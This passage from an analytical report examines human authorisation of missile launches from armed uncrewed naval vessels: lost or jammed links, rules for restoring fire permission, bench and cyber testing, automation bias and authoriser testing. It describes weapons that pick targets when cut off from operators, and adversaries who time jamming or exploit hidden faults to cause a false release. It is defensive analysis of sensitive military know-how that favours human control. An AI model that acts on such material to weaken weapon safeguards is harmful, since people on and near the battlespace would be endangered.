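Under the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed craft that lost communications could engage only targets that an authorised operator had already selected. The 2023 text omits this rule. A vessel that began choosing its own targets when jammed would have an autonomous mode, so in most cases it would still need approval from senior officials. They could have approved such a vessel under the 2012 text as well, so the change is smaller than it looks. However, the 2012 wording was more specific, and a designer could have copied it straight into a specification.

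Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised a related deletion. The 2012 directive called for systems robust enough to minimise failures that could lead to "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties", and the new version drops those words. A Pentagon official said this was for technical accuracy. The new text still requires protection against interference by unauthorised parties, so the deletion probably affects the argument over the word "control" more than the design of a release check.

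The exemption for weapons that defend uncrewed vessels is a bigger gap. It covers "operator-supervised" weapons, whose operators can step in and stop an engagement, but nobody can do that over a dead link. The definition concerns the weapon's design and leaves open whether the weapon still counts as supervised once an enemy has jammed its link. Scharre also points out that the exemption for weapons defending crewed ships is limited to time-critical or saturation attacks, while the one for uncrewed vessels has no such limit. A navy would have to write its own limits for the weapon.

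### The case for depending less on the link

Engineers have good reasons to want vessels that can operate on their own. According to NAVSEA, Kevin Green, the Navy engineer who called datalinks usually unreliable in 2018, said that weapon systems had to be "just as automated as the platforms themselves" to reduce the number of operators and work reliably beyond line of sight. His team's project had no funding for use in the fleet at the time.

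At the 2026 Sea Air Space exhibition near Washington, several manufacturers promoted their vessels as able to operate without human interaction if an enemy jammed communications, the Daily Caller News Foundation reports in *The Latest Sign Killer Robots Are Destined To Rule The Waves*. Andrew Loiselle, a retired rear admiral who advises the manufacturer Scientific Systems, said that "everybody's jamming everything" in Ukraine and Iran. His company was showing the Venom, a boat more than nine metres long that it had developed as a one-way attack craft. The Navy had not bought any, but Loiselle suggested that it could draw a "geographic fence" around an area and order the boats to hit anything that entered it.

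BlackSea Technologies showed the Chaser, a boat about five metres long with a mock cannon and missile launcher. Brian Fitzpatrick, who runs its maritime business, said that a vessel could continue its mission after losing communications, depending on the mission. The Daily Caller News Foundation inferred that this may include attacks. Fitzpatrick did not say so, and he added that the company was not building killer robots.

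The manufacturers' argument is convincing for navigation, since a vessel that can't sail home without a link is of little use in a war. It is much weaker for weapons, because if a vessel needs approval to fire only while its link works, jamming the link removes that requirement.

An enemy could wait until a neutral ship was inside the fence, or plant false signals like those in the Naval Postgraduate School's hospital-ship scenario, and then jam the vessel to cut off the person who might notice the mistake. A storm or a satellite outage would remove the same safeguard.

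Loiselle's fence is easiest to justify around a harbour mouth that civilian ships have already left. Even there, a commander should set the permission openly beforehand, with a time limit. It should be the same whether or not the link works, so that losing the link never gives the vessel a permission it did not already have.

### Jammed drones in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine provides the most evidence of weapons that keep operating after jamming. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that drones working without a constant human link have become fairly common there. "Working" could mean navigating, homing or choosing a target, and only choosing a target replaces the authoriser's decision.

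A drone can navigate without satellite signals by using inertial sensors and comparing its surroundings with a map. Homing begins after an operator has picked a target, for example by marking a vehicle on the video. Software then steers the drone towards it. If a jammer cuts the link when the drone is 600 metres from the target and flying at 30 metres a second, the drone hits the target 20 seconds later, acting on the operator's earlier decision.

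For decades, anti-ship missiles have homed in on their targets without a link after launch. Successful homing under jamming is good evidence that a missile can do this, but it is little evidence that a vessel can safely choose a target.

The evidence for drones that choose their own targets is thinner. Corbett wrote in 2025 that Ukraine had fielded a lethal autonomous drone with object-detection software, though its full capability was unknown. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, said that drones in a later test had full authority to select and strike targets without human oversight, according to Small Wars Journal. Kyiv has not confirmed his claim, and officially Ukraine does not field such systems.

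The distinction can also blur when a person remains involved. An article in The Cipher Brief on Ukraine's front line examines what happens when there are more targets than any operator can review and the fighting moves faster than people can react. The human safeguard may then be only nominal, with the software in effect choosing the target.

There is much less public evidence about boats. Ukraine has attacked Russian ships at sea with uncrewed boats, but accounts of those attacks seldom show whether an operator still had contact at the end. Many drones can't keep going without contact. When a speed limit disrupted Ukraine's satellite links in October 2026, many drones in the air crashed.

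### Oktenli's proposal

In an article of 19 August 2026 for the Modern War Institute, Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher in Washington, discusses what a weapon should do when a lost link returns. Most arguments about jamming concern what it should do when the link fails. In his example, a loitering munition has permission to attack inside an approved area. Its datalink drops, its satellite navigation becomes unreliable and smoke obscures its sensors, so its software correctly withdraws that permission. Then one clean position signal arrives, or the link briefly returns. If the software treats recovery as the reverse of failure, the munition regains full permission at once, and an enemy who controls the interference can choose when that happens.

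Oktenli's answer is to make the two directions unequal. Permissions should shrink immediately when a necessary condition fails, but return only after good evidence has lasted for some time, an independent source has confirmed it, or an operator has given fresh input. A mission may require several of these. The proposal has four parts:

1. **List the conditions for each action.** Navigating, transmitting, tracking a target and attacking it each need their own list, covering such things as the health of the sensors, the age of the data and nearby protected sites. Lawyers and commanders review the lists before anyone uses the weapon.
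2. **Write separate rules for losing and regaining permission.** One clean sensor reading should not cancel out 30 seconds of corrupted ones.
3. **Tie each permission to its evidence.** If the target track, navigation data, software version or policy changes before the attack, the old permission does not carry over.
4. **Attack the recovery rule in tests.** Testers should try to make permission return too early or switch back and forth.

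He would let the waiting time vary by weapon, since a defensive gun facing a saturation attack needs a different rule from a munition near civilians. In an earlier article, published by the Modern War Institute in June, he argued that a system should pause before a high-stakes action and abort if authority does not arrive in time, and that a mechanism outside the AI system should enforce this. The missile vessel's release check already does both.

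Waiting before switching back comes from control engineering, where it is called *hysteresis*. For example, a household thermostat that turns the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21 does not keep switching on and off at 20. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026), which applies the same idea to software agents, cites a 1999 theorem that a system that is stable in each of its states stays stable when it switches between them, provided it remains in each one long enough on average.

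*Cognitive Authority Recovery Architecture (CARA)*, a technical report, measures recovery with a score between 0 and 1, based on the trend in sensor trust, the integrity of the log, operator confirmation, whether anomalies have cleared, and how long the system has been locked out. The system then regains its permissions in up to four phases. Such a score could help decide when a vessel resumes its patrol. For a weapon launch, operator confirmation must be a separate condition, so that healthy sensors and a long wait cannot make up for its absence.

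Oktenli's proposal gives designers a sound set of questions, but he offers no trial showing that it works. Its third part also needs to tolerate small changes in a target's track. The track changes with every radar reading, so a literal version would cancel each approval within seconds.

### Does constant jamming create a safe area?

Oktenli raises the objection that if jamming takes away a weapon's permission to fire, an enemy can protect its ships by jamming constantly. He replies that leaving permissions unchanged does not defeat the jamming and "simply converts uncertainty into permission". He would have the weapon lose only the permissions whose supporting evidence has failed. It could still navigate, track, relay data or return, and it might still attack some kinds of target if several independent sensors aboard agreed.

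That reply only partly answers the objection. In the working case, the vessel has no sensor that can detect a frigate 150 kilometres away, and its first requirement forbids a launch without a person's authorisation. So the frigate is safe from this vessel as long as every route for an order stays blocked.

The protection has limits, however. The enemy has to block the vessel's receiver, the satellite or the authoriser's transmitter, which jamming the sea around the frigate would not do, and it has to do this for every vessel in range. Suppose four vessels have separate links and the enemy can block each one 70% of the time. If the failures are independent, all four are out of contact together only 24% of the time. A jammer that transmits constantly is also easier to find, and crewed ships and aircraft can still attack the jammer and the frigate.

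Intermittent jamming is harder for the proposal to handle. Suppose an enemy leaves the link clear for five seconds in every 30. A vessel that restores permission after the first good message gets it back twice a minute, at times the enemy chooses. Requiring 60 clean seconds first would prevent this, but the enemy could then block permission indefinitely, and save power, by jamming for only one second in every minute, less than 2% of the time. A long waiting period therefore makes intermittent jamming more effective at preventing launches, and Oktenli warns that such interference is also cheaper and harder to locate.

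Requiring fresh human input solves most of this problem for a missile vessel. A signed order proves who sent it even if the link worked for only two seconds, so the release check doesn't need to wait for a steady link. A reliable position is worth waiting for, because one plausible satellite fix after a period of spoofing is weak evidence of where the vessel is. If the escort is close enough, its radar can independently confirm the position sooner.

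### Ten minutes with a broken link

In the working case, an authorisation given at minute 0 expires at minute 2. Suppose a navy extends the authorisation to ten minutes to give the vessel time to reach its firing area, on the understanding that the authoriser can cancel until launch. The five-minute limit on the target's position still applies. The link drops at minute 2 and returns for 20 seconds at minute 6, when the vessel receives a new target position from the tracking aircraft.

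| Minute | Event | If permission returns with the link | Under Oktenli's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The authoriser approves missile 5 against a frigate | Missile 5 may fire | Missile 5 may fire |
| 2 | The link drops | Nothing may fire | Nothing may fire |
| 5 | The target's position becomes too old | Nothing may fire | Nothing may fire |
| 6 | The link returns for 20 seconds with a new position | Missile 5 may fire at the new position | Nothing may fire unless a new authorisation arrives |
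| 10 | The first authorisation expires | Nothing may fire | Nothing may fire on the first authorisation |

For the first two minutes, the vessel may launch missile 5 because a person has approved that launch, the position is recent and the authoriser can still cancel. If the missile launches at minute 1, it arrives at about minute 11. The lost link and the expiry time don't affect it after launch, because they restrict only the launch itself.

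The vessel should hold fire from minute 2, because the navy accepted a ten-minute authorisation only on the basis that someone could cancel it, and with contact lost nobody can. A commander could reasonably object that a person approved the launch and that the position stays usable for three more minutes. Directive 3000.09 would also allow the vessel to finish the engagement. Even if the vessel is set to hold fire, it could still launch at two and a half minutes, because it may take up to 50 seconds to notice the loss. The original two-minute limit would have prevented that launch.

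At minute 5, the position reaches its limit, so the release check would refuse the order even if the link had never failed.

The two designs differ at minute 6. If permission returns with the link, the software has a working connection, a recent position and an authorisation with four minutes left, so it can launch even though nobody has looked at the target again. The frigate could have moved 5.6 kilometres since the approval, so the new position might be that of any ship in a circle of about 97 square kilometres. If the aircraft has picked up a ferry by mistake, the vessel will fire at the ferry under an approval meant for the frigate.

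Missile 5 stays locked under Oktenli's rules because the old approval no longer matches the evidence and the link has been steady for only a few seconds. The authoriser can still use the 20 seconds. If the headquarters has kept its own connection to the tracking aircraft, the authoriser can check the frigate while the link is down and prepare a new order that is short enough for even a slow radio to send in time.

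The new order should name missile 5 again. If missile 5 had already launched when the link dropped, an order for missile 6 could send a second weapon at the same ship.

If the authoriser signs the new order at minute 6 and makes it valid for the usual two minutes, the vessel may fire missile 5 until minute 8, even though the link fails again after 20 seconds. The authoriser accepted being unable to cancel the order during that short period. At minute 10, the first authorisation expires, and the release check must record it as void so that no later signal can revive it. If the new order does not arrive, the vessel continues its patrol with all its missiles locked.

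## Testing the system and the people who authorise

A navy should test the vessel in stages, starting with the drawings and ending with a live missile. Faults are cheapest to fix at the drawing stage, and each stage can reveal some that the others miss. It should also test the authoriser, because the release check will pass a mistaken order if the right person has signed it.

### From the drawings to the test bench

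In a design review, engineers who did not design the vessel trace every path by which current could reach an igniter. They may find a maintenance socket that bypasses the release check, or a shared power supply, but they cannot tell whether the shipyard wired the vessel as drawn.

A review team can estimate how many faults it misses. Suppose a colleague plants 10 faults in the drawings, and the reviewers find 8 of them along with 12 genuine ones. If genuine faults are as easy to spot as planted ones, there were about 15 genuine faults, and about 3 remain. Genuine faults are often subtler, so more than 3 may remain.

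On the bench, testers connect the real release check to a dummy igniter, send it valid and invalid orders, and measure whether current flows. They repeat this with faults such as a power cut halfway through a launch or a disabled relay. Ten conditions with three settings each give 59,049 combinations, which a machine running one per second can test in under 17 hours.

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems, mentions two other methods that suit a release check. *Fuzz testing* feeds a program random and unexpected inputs. *Differential testing* gives the same input to two similar programs, and any difference in their outputs suggests a fault.

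Indoor bench tests cannot show how the equipment behaves after a month of salt and vibration, or whether an order would get through jamming.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose the release check refuses all of n bad orders. If its true rate of false release is p and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% gives the highest rate that the record leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

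(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.

| Clean trials | False-release rate they support |
|---|---|
| 30 | Under 10% |
| 300 | Under 1% |
| 3,000 | Under 0.1% |
| 3,000,000 | Under one in a million |

If a release check rejects all 300 bad orders in a test, the result supports only the claim that it wrongly accepts under 1% of such orders. A check that wrongly accepted one bad order in 150 would still pass the test about 13% of the time.

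Three million bench trials at one a second would take 35 days, which is practical, but nobody could fire three million missiles. In May 2025 the US Navy fired 30 Mk 48 torpedoes in two fleet exercises, according to the *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) of the Pentagon's independent test office, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). Thirty missile firings without a false release would support only the claim that the false-release rate is under 10%.

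The trials also have to differ from one another. The release check's software responds the same way to the same order, so sending one altered order 300 times amounts to a single trial. If a false release occurs, the team should find the cause, correct it and start counting again, because the earlier trials tested a different design.

Denied release needs its own test. The working requirement is that at least 95 of every 100 valid orders produce a launch within a minute. Fifty-nine successes in a row would support that at 95% confidence, but a system with a true success rate of 97% would achieve this only about one time in six. With 1,000 attempts and up to 38 failures allowed, the same system would pass about 94% of the time, while one with a true rate of exactly 95% would pass less than 5% of the time. Orders to a dummy igniter cost almost nothing, so the longer trial is worth running, once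 from the ship and once from the shore.

This arithmetic does not cover an adversary who adapts. Suppose a programming error makes the release check accept any order in which one 32-bit field holds a particular value. A random test hits that value about once in 4.3 billion attempts, so three million trials would almost certainly miss it. An attacker who captures a vessel and studies its software may find the value and can then use it to cause a false release every time.

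### Authorised attacks

The navy therefore also has to employ a cyber team to attack the system. With written permission and no live missile aboard, the team tries to cause, alter, replay or block a release. It makes more sense for the team to report its results alongside the effort it spent than as a success rate. For example, it might report that three people with the source code and full access to a vessel worked for 40 days, blocked orders twice and never closed the firing circuit. A better team, or one with another month, might still close it.

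The team should attack more than the vessel. *A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies* (Shrestha, Ababneh and colleagues, 2025) divides a drone's mission into seven phases, from planning to emergencies, and its system into five parts: hardware, software, network link, control station and cloud. The 35 combinations are useful for checking what a test plan has left out. The survey also mentions a virus that recorded pilots' keystrokes on control computers for American Predator and Reaper drones in 2011. It had spread on removable drives, so a test confined to the aircraft and their radio links would have missed it.

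The best-known official review of such tests is a 2018 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO analysed cyber test reports and interviewed officials from nine major weapon programmes, according to HSToday's *Defense Dept Just Beginning to Grapple with Scale of Weapon Systems*. It reported that testers had found serious vulnerabilities in nearly all the weapons they examined between 2012 and 2017, often with simple tools. One two-person team got into a system within an hour and had full control within a day. In another test, the team deliberately rebooted a system, but its operators did not suspect an attack because it often crashed. On a missile vessel, testers should therefore record whether anyone noticed the attack, as well as whether it worked.

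In its newest results, for fiscal 2025, DOT&E judged six of 12 systems survivable (able to withstand the expected threats). It judged four not survivable and two partly survivable, mainly because of cyber vulnerabilities. Over the previous nine years it had judged only 30% of systems survivable, but 12 systems are too few to establish an improvement. DOT&E also reports that its evidence is limited, partly because testers could not touch some networks and subsystems. If these included the authoriser's terminal or the release check, a favourable report would provide little evidence about false release.

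### Jamming at sea and live firing

A jamming trial measures how many valid orders arrive in time. Testers need permission to transmit, and they may have to limit power and frequencies to protect civilian users, so the jamming will often be weaker than an enemy's. DOT&E wants the Pentagon to buy a larger and more varied set of equipment that imitates enemy jamming of satellite navigation and datalinks.

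Testers should spread the attempts over many days. If they send 1,000 orders in ten sessions, and conditions hardly change within each session, the results are closer to ten independent trials than to 1,000. The attempts should include rough seas, several jammer positions, intermittent jamming and, for high-frequency radio, both day and night. Testers should also cut and restore the link at times the designers do not know in advance, and check that no permission to fire returns by itself.

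Even a large trial may not predict performance elsewhere. Defense Daily reports that the Navy tested Knifefish, an uncrewed underwater craft that hunts mines, in areas like those where its developers had tuned its classification software. DOT&E therefore could not say how well it would perform in unfamiliar areas. Testing a control link only in home waters likewise leaves its performance elsewhere uncertain.

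Live firing comes last. It tests whether the hatch, igniter, missile and release check work together, and whether the record of used authorisations survives the shock of a launch. Before the launch, with the range clear, testers can send several orders that the vessel must refuse. There will be far too few firings to establish that the rate of false release is low.

The American think tank CNAS (2025) argues that safety rules for tests should reflect the different risk to life when a platform has nobody aboard. That is sensible for storms and collisions, where the navy can risk the vessel itself, but a live missile still endangers people elsewhere on the range.

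### What happened to the Marine Corps's armed boat

The Marine Corps's Long Range Unmanned Surface Vessel is one of the few armed uncrewed boats with a public record of official testing. It was meant to sail to a patrol area largely by itself, wait there and launch loitering munitions at ships. The Marines tested five prototypes in April and May 2023. According to DOT&E's *Long Range Unmanned Surface Vessel (LRUSV)*, the tests were sufficient to show that a boat could direct itself to its patrol area, fire at simulated targets and manoeuvre safely when it met other vessels.

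Nobody collected data on whether the boat could survive a cyberattack. The Marine Corps had approved the test strategy in November 2021, 15 months before the programme came under DOT&E's oversight, and that strategy did not require a cyber evaluation. DOT&E recommended one before any operational use.

The Marine Corps ended that phase of the programme in September 2023, after deciding that future versions should concentrate on sensors. DOT&E doesn't link the decision to the test results. It completed a classified report on the trial in May 2024 and expected to resume oversight when the programme returned in fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026. Its latest annual report has no entry for the boat. Naval Today's *HII, MetalCraft Marine deliver USV prototypes to US Marine Corps* (2026) reports that the Marine Corps has meanwhile received two smaller, 8.2-metre uncrewed prototypes.

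The Navy's mine-hunting package for its Littoral Combat Ships, which includes an uncrewed boat, had a similar gap in cyber testing. The Navy postponed a cyber evaluation planned for fiscal 2024 because the ship was unavailable, and its programme office has since told DOT&E that it does not intend to carry one out. A smaller test aboard USS Canberra was too limited to show whether the package is secure against cyber attack.

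Outside scrutiny is also declining. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to shrink, and its civilian posts fell from 126 (106 of them filled) to 30. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that the cuts left gaps in electronic warfare expertise, which jamming trials particularly need. It also reports that 90 of the 173 programmes under oversight in May 2025 later came off the list. DOT&E's report still lists 173 at the end of September, so it is unclear when the 90 were removed.

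The Marine boat was on the *middle tier of acquisition*, a fast route for new weapons. By February 2026 DOT&E oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on that route, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that some DOT&E staff worry the armed services could use the route to avoid certain tests. A navy that wants independent evidence about a missile vessel may therefore have to write the tests into its contracts, because an outside office may not ask for them.

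### What Manual 5000.101 asks for

The manual took effect in December 2024. It covers AI-enabled and autonomous systems and focuses on software that learns from labelled examples. It excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and reward, until test methods mature.

Testers must keep a set of test data that the developers never see. It should resemble real operations and include wrong inputs and unfamiliar situations. For instance, if a navy trained ship-recognition software on clear daylight pictures, the hidden set could include ferries at dusk. Live-fire tests, which examine how well a system withstands attack, must cover attempts to corrupt the AI's data, deceive the AI or extract information from it. Programme managers have to decide in advance what would trigger new tests after the system enters service.

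The manual also requires tests of how people and machines work together. Testers have to measure how often the system does its tasks correctly, how often it does something unintended, and how well users can predict its actions and respond when it behaves unexpectedly. These measurements apply directly to an authoriser whose screen shows a target chosen by software.

However, the manual sets no number of trials and no pass mark. It suits an authoriser's AI adviser better than a simple, predictable release check, for which the bench tests matter more. Guidance for earlier tests has also grown. The Pentagon, now called the Department of War, has issued a new manual on cyber tests during development (Jamison, 2026, *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual*). Under the department's engineering guidance, such tests should show that safety-critical functions can recover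 after an attack.

### How often people accept bad advice

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion too readily, or to miss a problem because the machine has not reported it. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had 80 students monitor instruments in a simple flight simulation, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, the students using it missed the event 41% of the time, compared with 3% for students without an aid. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, they followed it about 65% of the time, although other instruments showed it was wrong.

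*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook et al., 2024) reports two experiments with 558 people. Participants judged from brief images whether a target was an enemy or a civilian, then heard a robot's advice, which was random, and could change their minds. When the robot disagreed, most people reversed their judgement, and accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%.

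Training does not remove automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a course on using AI. Each doctor was given six cases with advice from an AI system. Those who received sound advice scored about 85%, while those whose advice contained deliberate errors in three cases scored about 73%.

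One proposed remedy is to make people commit to an answer before they see the machine's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this and similar measures in a study of 199 people. Participants given these measures relied less on wrong advice than those given only explanations. But Holbrook's participants also answered first and still changed their minds. Answering first probably helps, but the authoriser also needs evidence good enough to defend that answer.

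None of these participants were officers authorising missiles, and most had little at stake. The results are good evidence that the bias exists, but a navy cannot use them to predict how strong it will be at a naval console. To measure that, the navy has to test its own authorisers with its own screens.

### How many vessels one person can handle

Cummings and Guerlain (2007), in *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles*, asked 42 US Navy personnel to redirect simulated missiles in flight to urgent targets. Each person handled 8, 12 or 16 missiles. Performance and awareness of the situation fell markedly at 16. The researchers suggested that performance starts to suffer when people are busy more than 70% of the time.

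If a careful authorisation takes 40 seconds and a target's position remains usable for five minutes, an authoriser who stays below that limit can complete about five authorisations in that time. Authorising a salvo of 16 missiles would take about 15 minutes, so the navy would need more authorisers, fewer missiles per salvo or fresh target positions along the way.

A study by Julie Adams and colleagues, which Oregon State University publicised in 2025, gives a much larger number. It found that one person could supervise more than 100 air and ground robots in a military exercise. The person's estimated workload often crossed the overload threshold, though only for minutes at a time, and those minutes could coincide with a launch. The figure shouldn't set the number of missiles per authoriser, because assigning robots to search buildings is a different job from deciding whether a ship is a lawful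 target.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March a missile hit a British Tornado and killed both crew members. The system had classified the Tornado, whose identification equipment was not working, as an incoming missile that homes on radar. The British inquiry found that the battery's training had focused on recognising generic threats rather than identifying false alarms. The battery's crew also lacked communications that would have given them a wider picture.

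On 2 April another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Scharre says in *Army of None* (2018) that the radar had shown a false ballistic missile, and that commanders ordered the launchers to be ready in case it was real. The system was in an automatic mode, so readying the launchers let it fire. That is another reason to keep the arming and firing messages separate.

In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded that the system operated largely automatically and that crews had learned to trust its software. People were present in both cases, but they had too little time, information or practice at questioning the machine's output to stop it.

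### What the authoriser must see

The screen should give the authoriser reasons to say no as clearly as reasons to say yes:

- what the target appears to be, which sensors support that, and which disagree
- the age of the target's position and how far the ship could have moved since
- other ships within the area the missile may search, and anything the sensors cannot see
- the vessel and missile concerned, and any earlier launch at the same target
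- the time left, with "refuse" as easy to choose as "approve"

At least one source must be independent of the software that proposed the target, since two displays fed by the same faulty track will show the same error.

Real authorisers should take part in tests of that screen. GAO's *Navy Shipbuilding* (2026) found that Navy policy does not ensure that the people who will use a new ship consistently participate in its operational testing. DOT&E notes that surveys are often the only way to assess workload and frustration. A log of what the authoriser opened and when is better evidence of what they checked, because people can misremember. In a 1998 simulator study by Mosier and colleagues, some airline pilots later remembered warning signs that had never appeared.

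### Planting wrong cases

If one proposed attack in a thousand is wrong, an authoriser who approves everything is right 99.9% of the time. Tests must therefore include a much higher proportion of wrong proposals than real operations do.

People are more likely to miss things that appear rarely. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for tools in images resembling airport baggage scans. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when one in a hundred did. An authoriser will therefore catch a larger share of errors in a test that contains many than in service, where errors are rare.

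A reasonable plan is to use a higher proportion of wrong cases in the qualifying test than in later practice. To qualify, each authoriser could judge 120 cases, half of them wrong. Approving none of the 60 wrong ones would support an error rate under 5% in those conditions. Afterwards, about one practice case in ten could be wrong. At 20 cases a week, collecting another 59 wrong ones would take about 30 weeks. The number of wrong cases should vary from week to week, because people who know that two are coming will stop looking once they have found two.

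The wrong cases should differ in kind and difficulty. They could include a ferry labelled as a frigate, an expired position, a second order against a ship already under attack, and a target that becomes unlawful while the authoriser is deciding. Practice orders need separate keys that no real vessel accepts. The navy should never mix practice cases into a live operation, because an authoriser who thinks a strange target may be a drill could approve a real attack by mistake.

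### Spotting a routine yes

The navy has to count both the wrong cases an authoriser approves and the sound cases they refuse, because the number of approvals alone will not reveal a careless authoriser. Suppose two people each judge 80 sound cases and 20 wrong ones. The first refuses 18 of the wrong cases and two of the sound ones. The second refuses one wrong case and two sound ones. The second approves 97 of the 100 cases and looks efficient, but hardly distinguishes sound cases from wrong ones. A third person who refused everything would catch all the wrong cases but would be no use either, because they would also block every sound one.

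Decision times can help show whether people read the evidence before authorising weapon release. Someone who takes four seconds over both a clear case and one with conflicting sensor readings is probably not reading it. It is better to check whether people spend longer on difficult cases and open the conflicting evidence than to set a minimum time, because they can learn to wait 20 seconds and then press the button.

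Supervisors should also run the test late in a watch, with decision requests from several vessels arriving at once. If many authorisers miss the same error, the navy should change the screen or the workload before it blames them.

### An acceptance checklist

Before accepting a missile vessel, the navy should have evidence for each of these items. The numbers are based on the working requirement and would change with it.

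| What the navy needs to establish | Evidence |
|---|---|
| No path to an igniter bypasses the release check | Independent design review, inspection of the finished wiring, and tests with each single fault in turn |
| The release check refuses bad orders | Three million different bad orders on the bench without a false release, plus the full log |
| One authorisation enables one launch at most | Power cuts at every step of the launch sequence, followed by copies of the used order |
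| The missile holds the target that the authoriser signed | Bench tests that change the target data after signing, and a comparison at live firing |
| Valid orders arrive in time | 1,000 attempts from the ship and 1,000 from shore under the agreed jamming, over many days, with no more than 38 failures in either set |
| Skilled attackers cannot readily cause a release | An independent cyber team's report of its size, time, access and results, and a second test after repairs |
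| Losing and regaining contact adds no permission | Sea trials with interruptions that the designers did not choose |
| The vessel stays ready without a crew | A 30-day unattended patrol that ends with a live firing |
| AI advice is reliable enough to show to the authoriser | Results on data that the developers never saw, including unfamiliar conditions |
| Authorisers refuse wrong orders and approve sound ones | Scores for each person, at full workload and on the real screen |
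| The tests cover the vessel the navy will receive | Matching software versions and a list of everything that was off-limits to testers |

The Marine Corps's boat could fire at simulated targets, but there were no test results to record for cyberattack. A navy could accept such a gap in an emergency, but a named official should sign for it and state how long the exception lasts.

Acceptance covers one version of the system. After a software update, testers can repeat the machine's bench tests in a few weeks, and the cyber team should re-examine whatever changed. A new screen requires retesting the authorisers, even if the vessel is unchanged.
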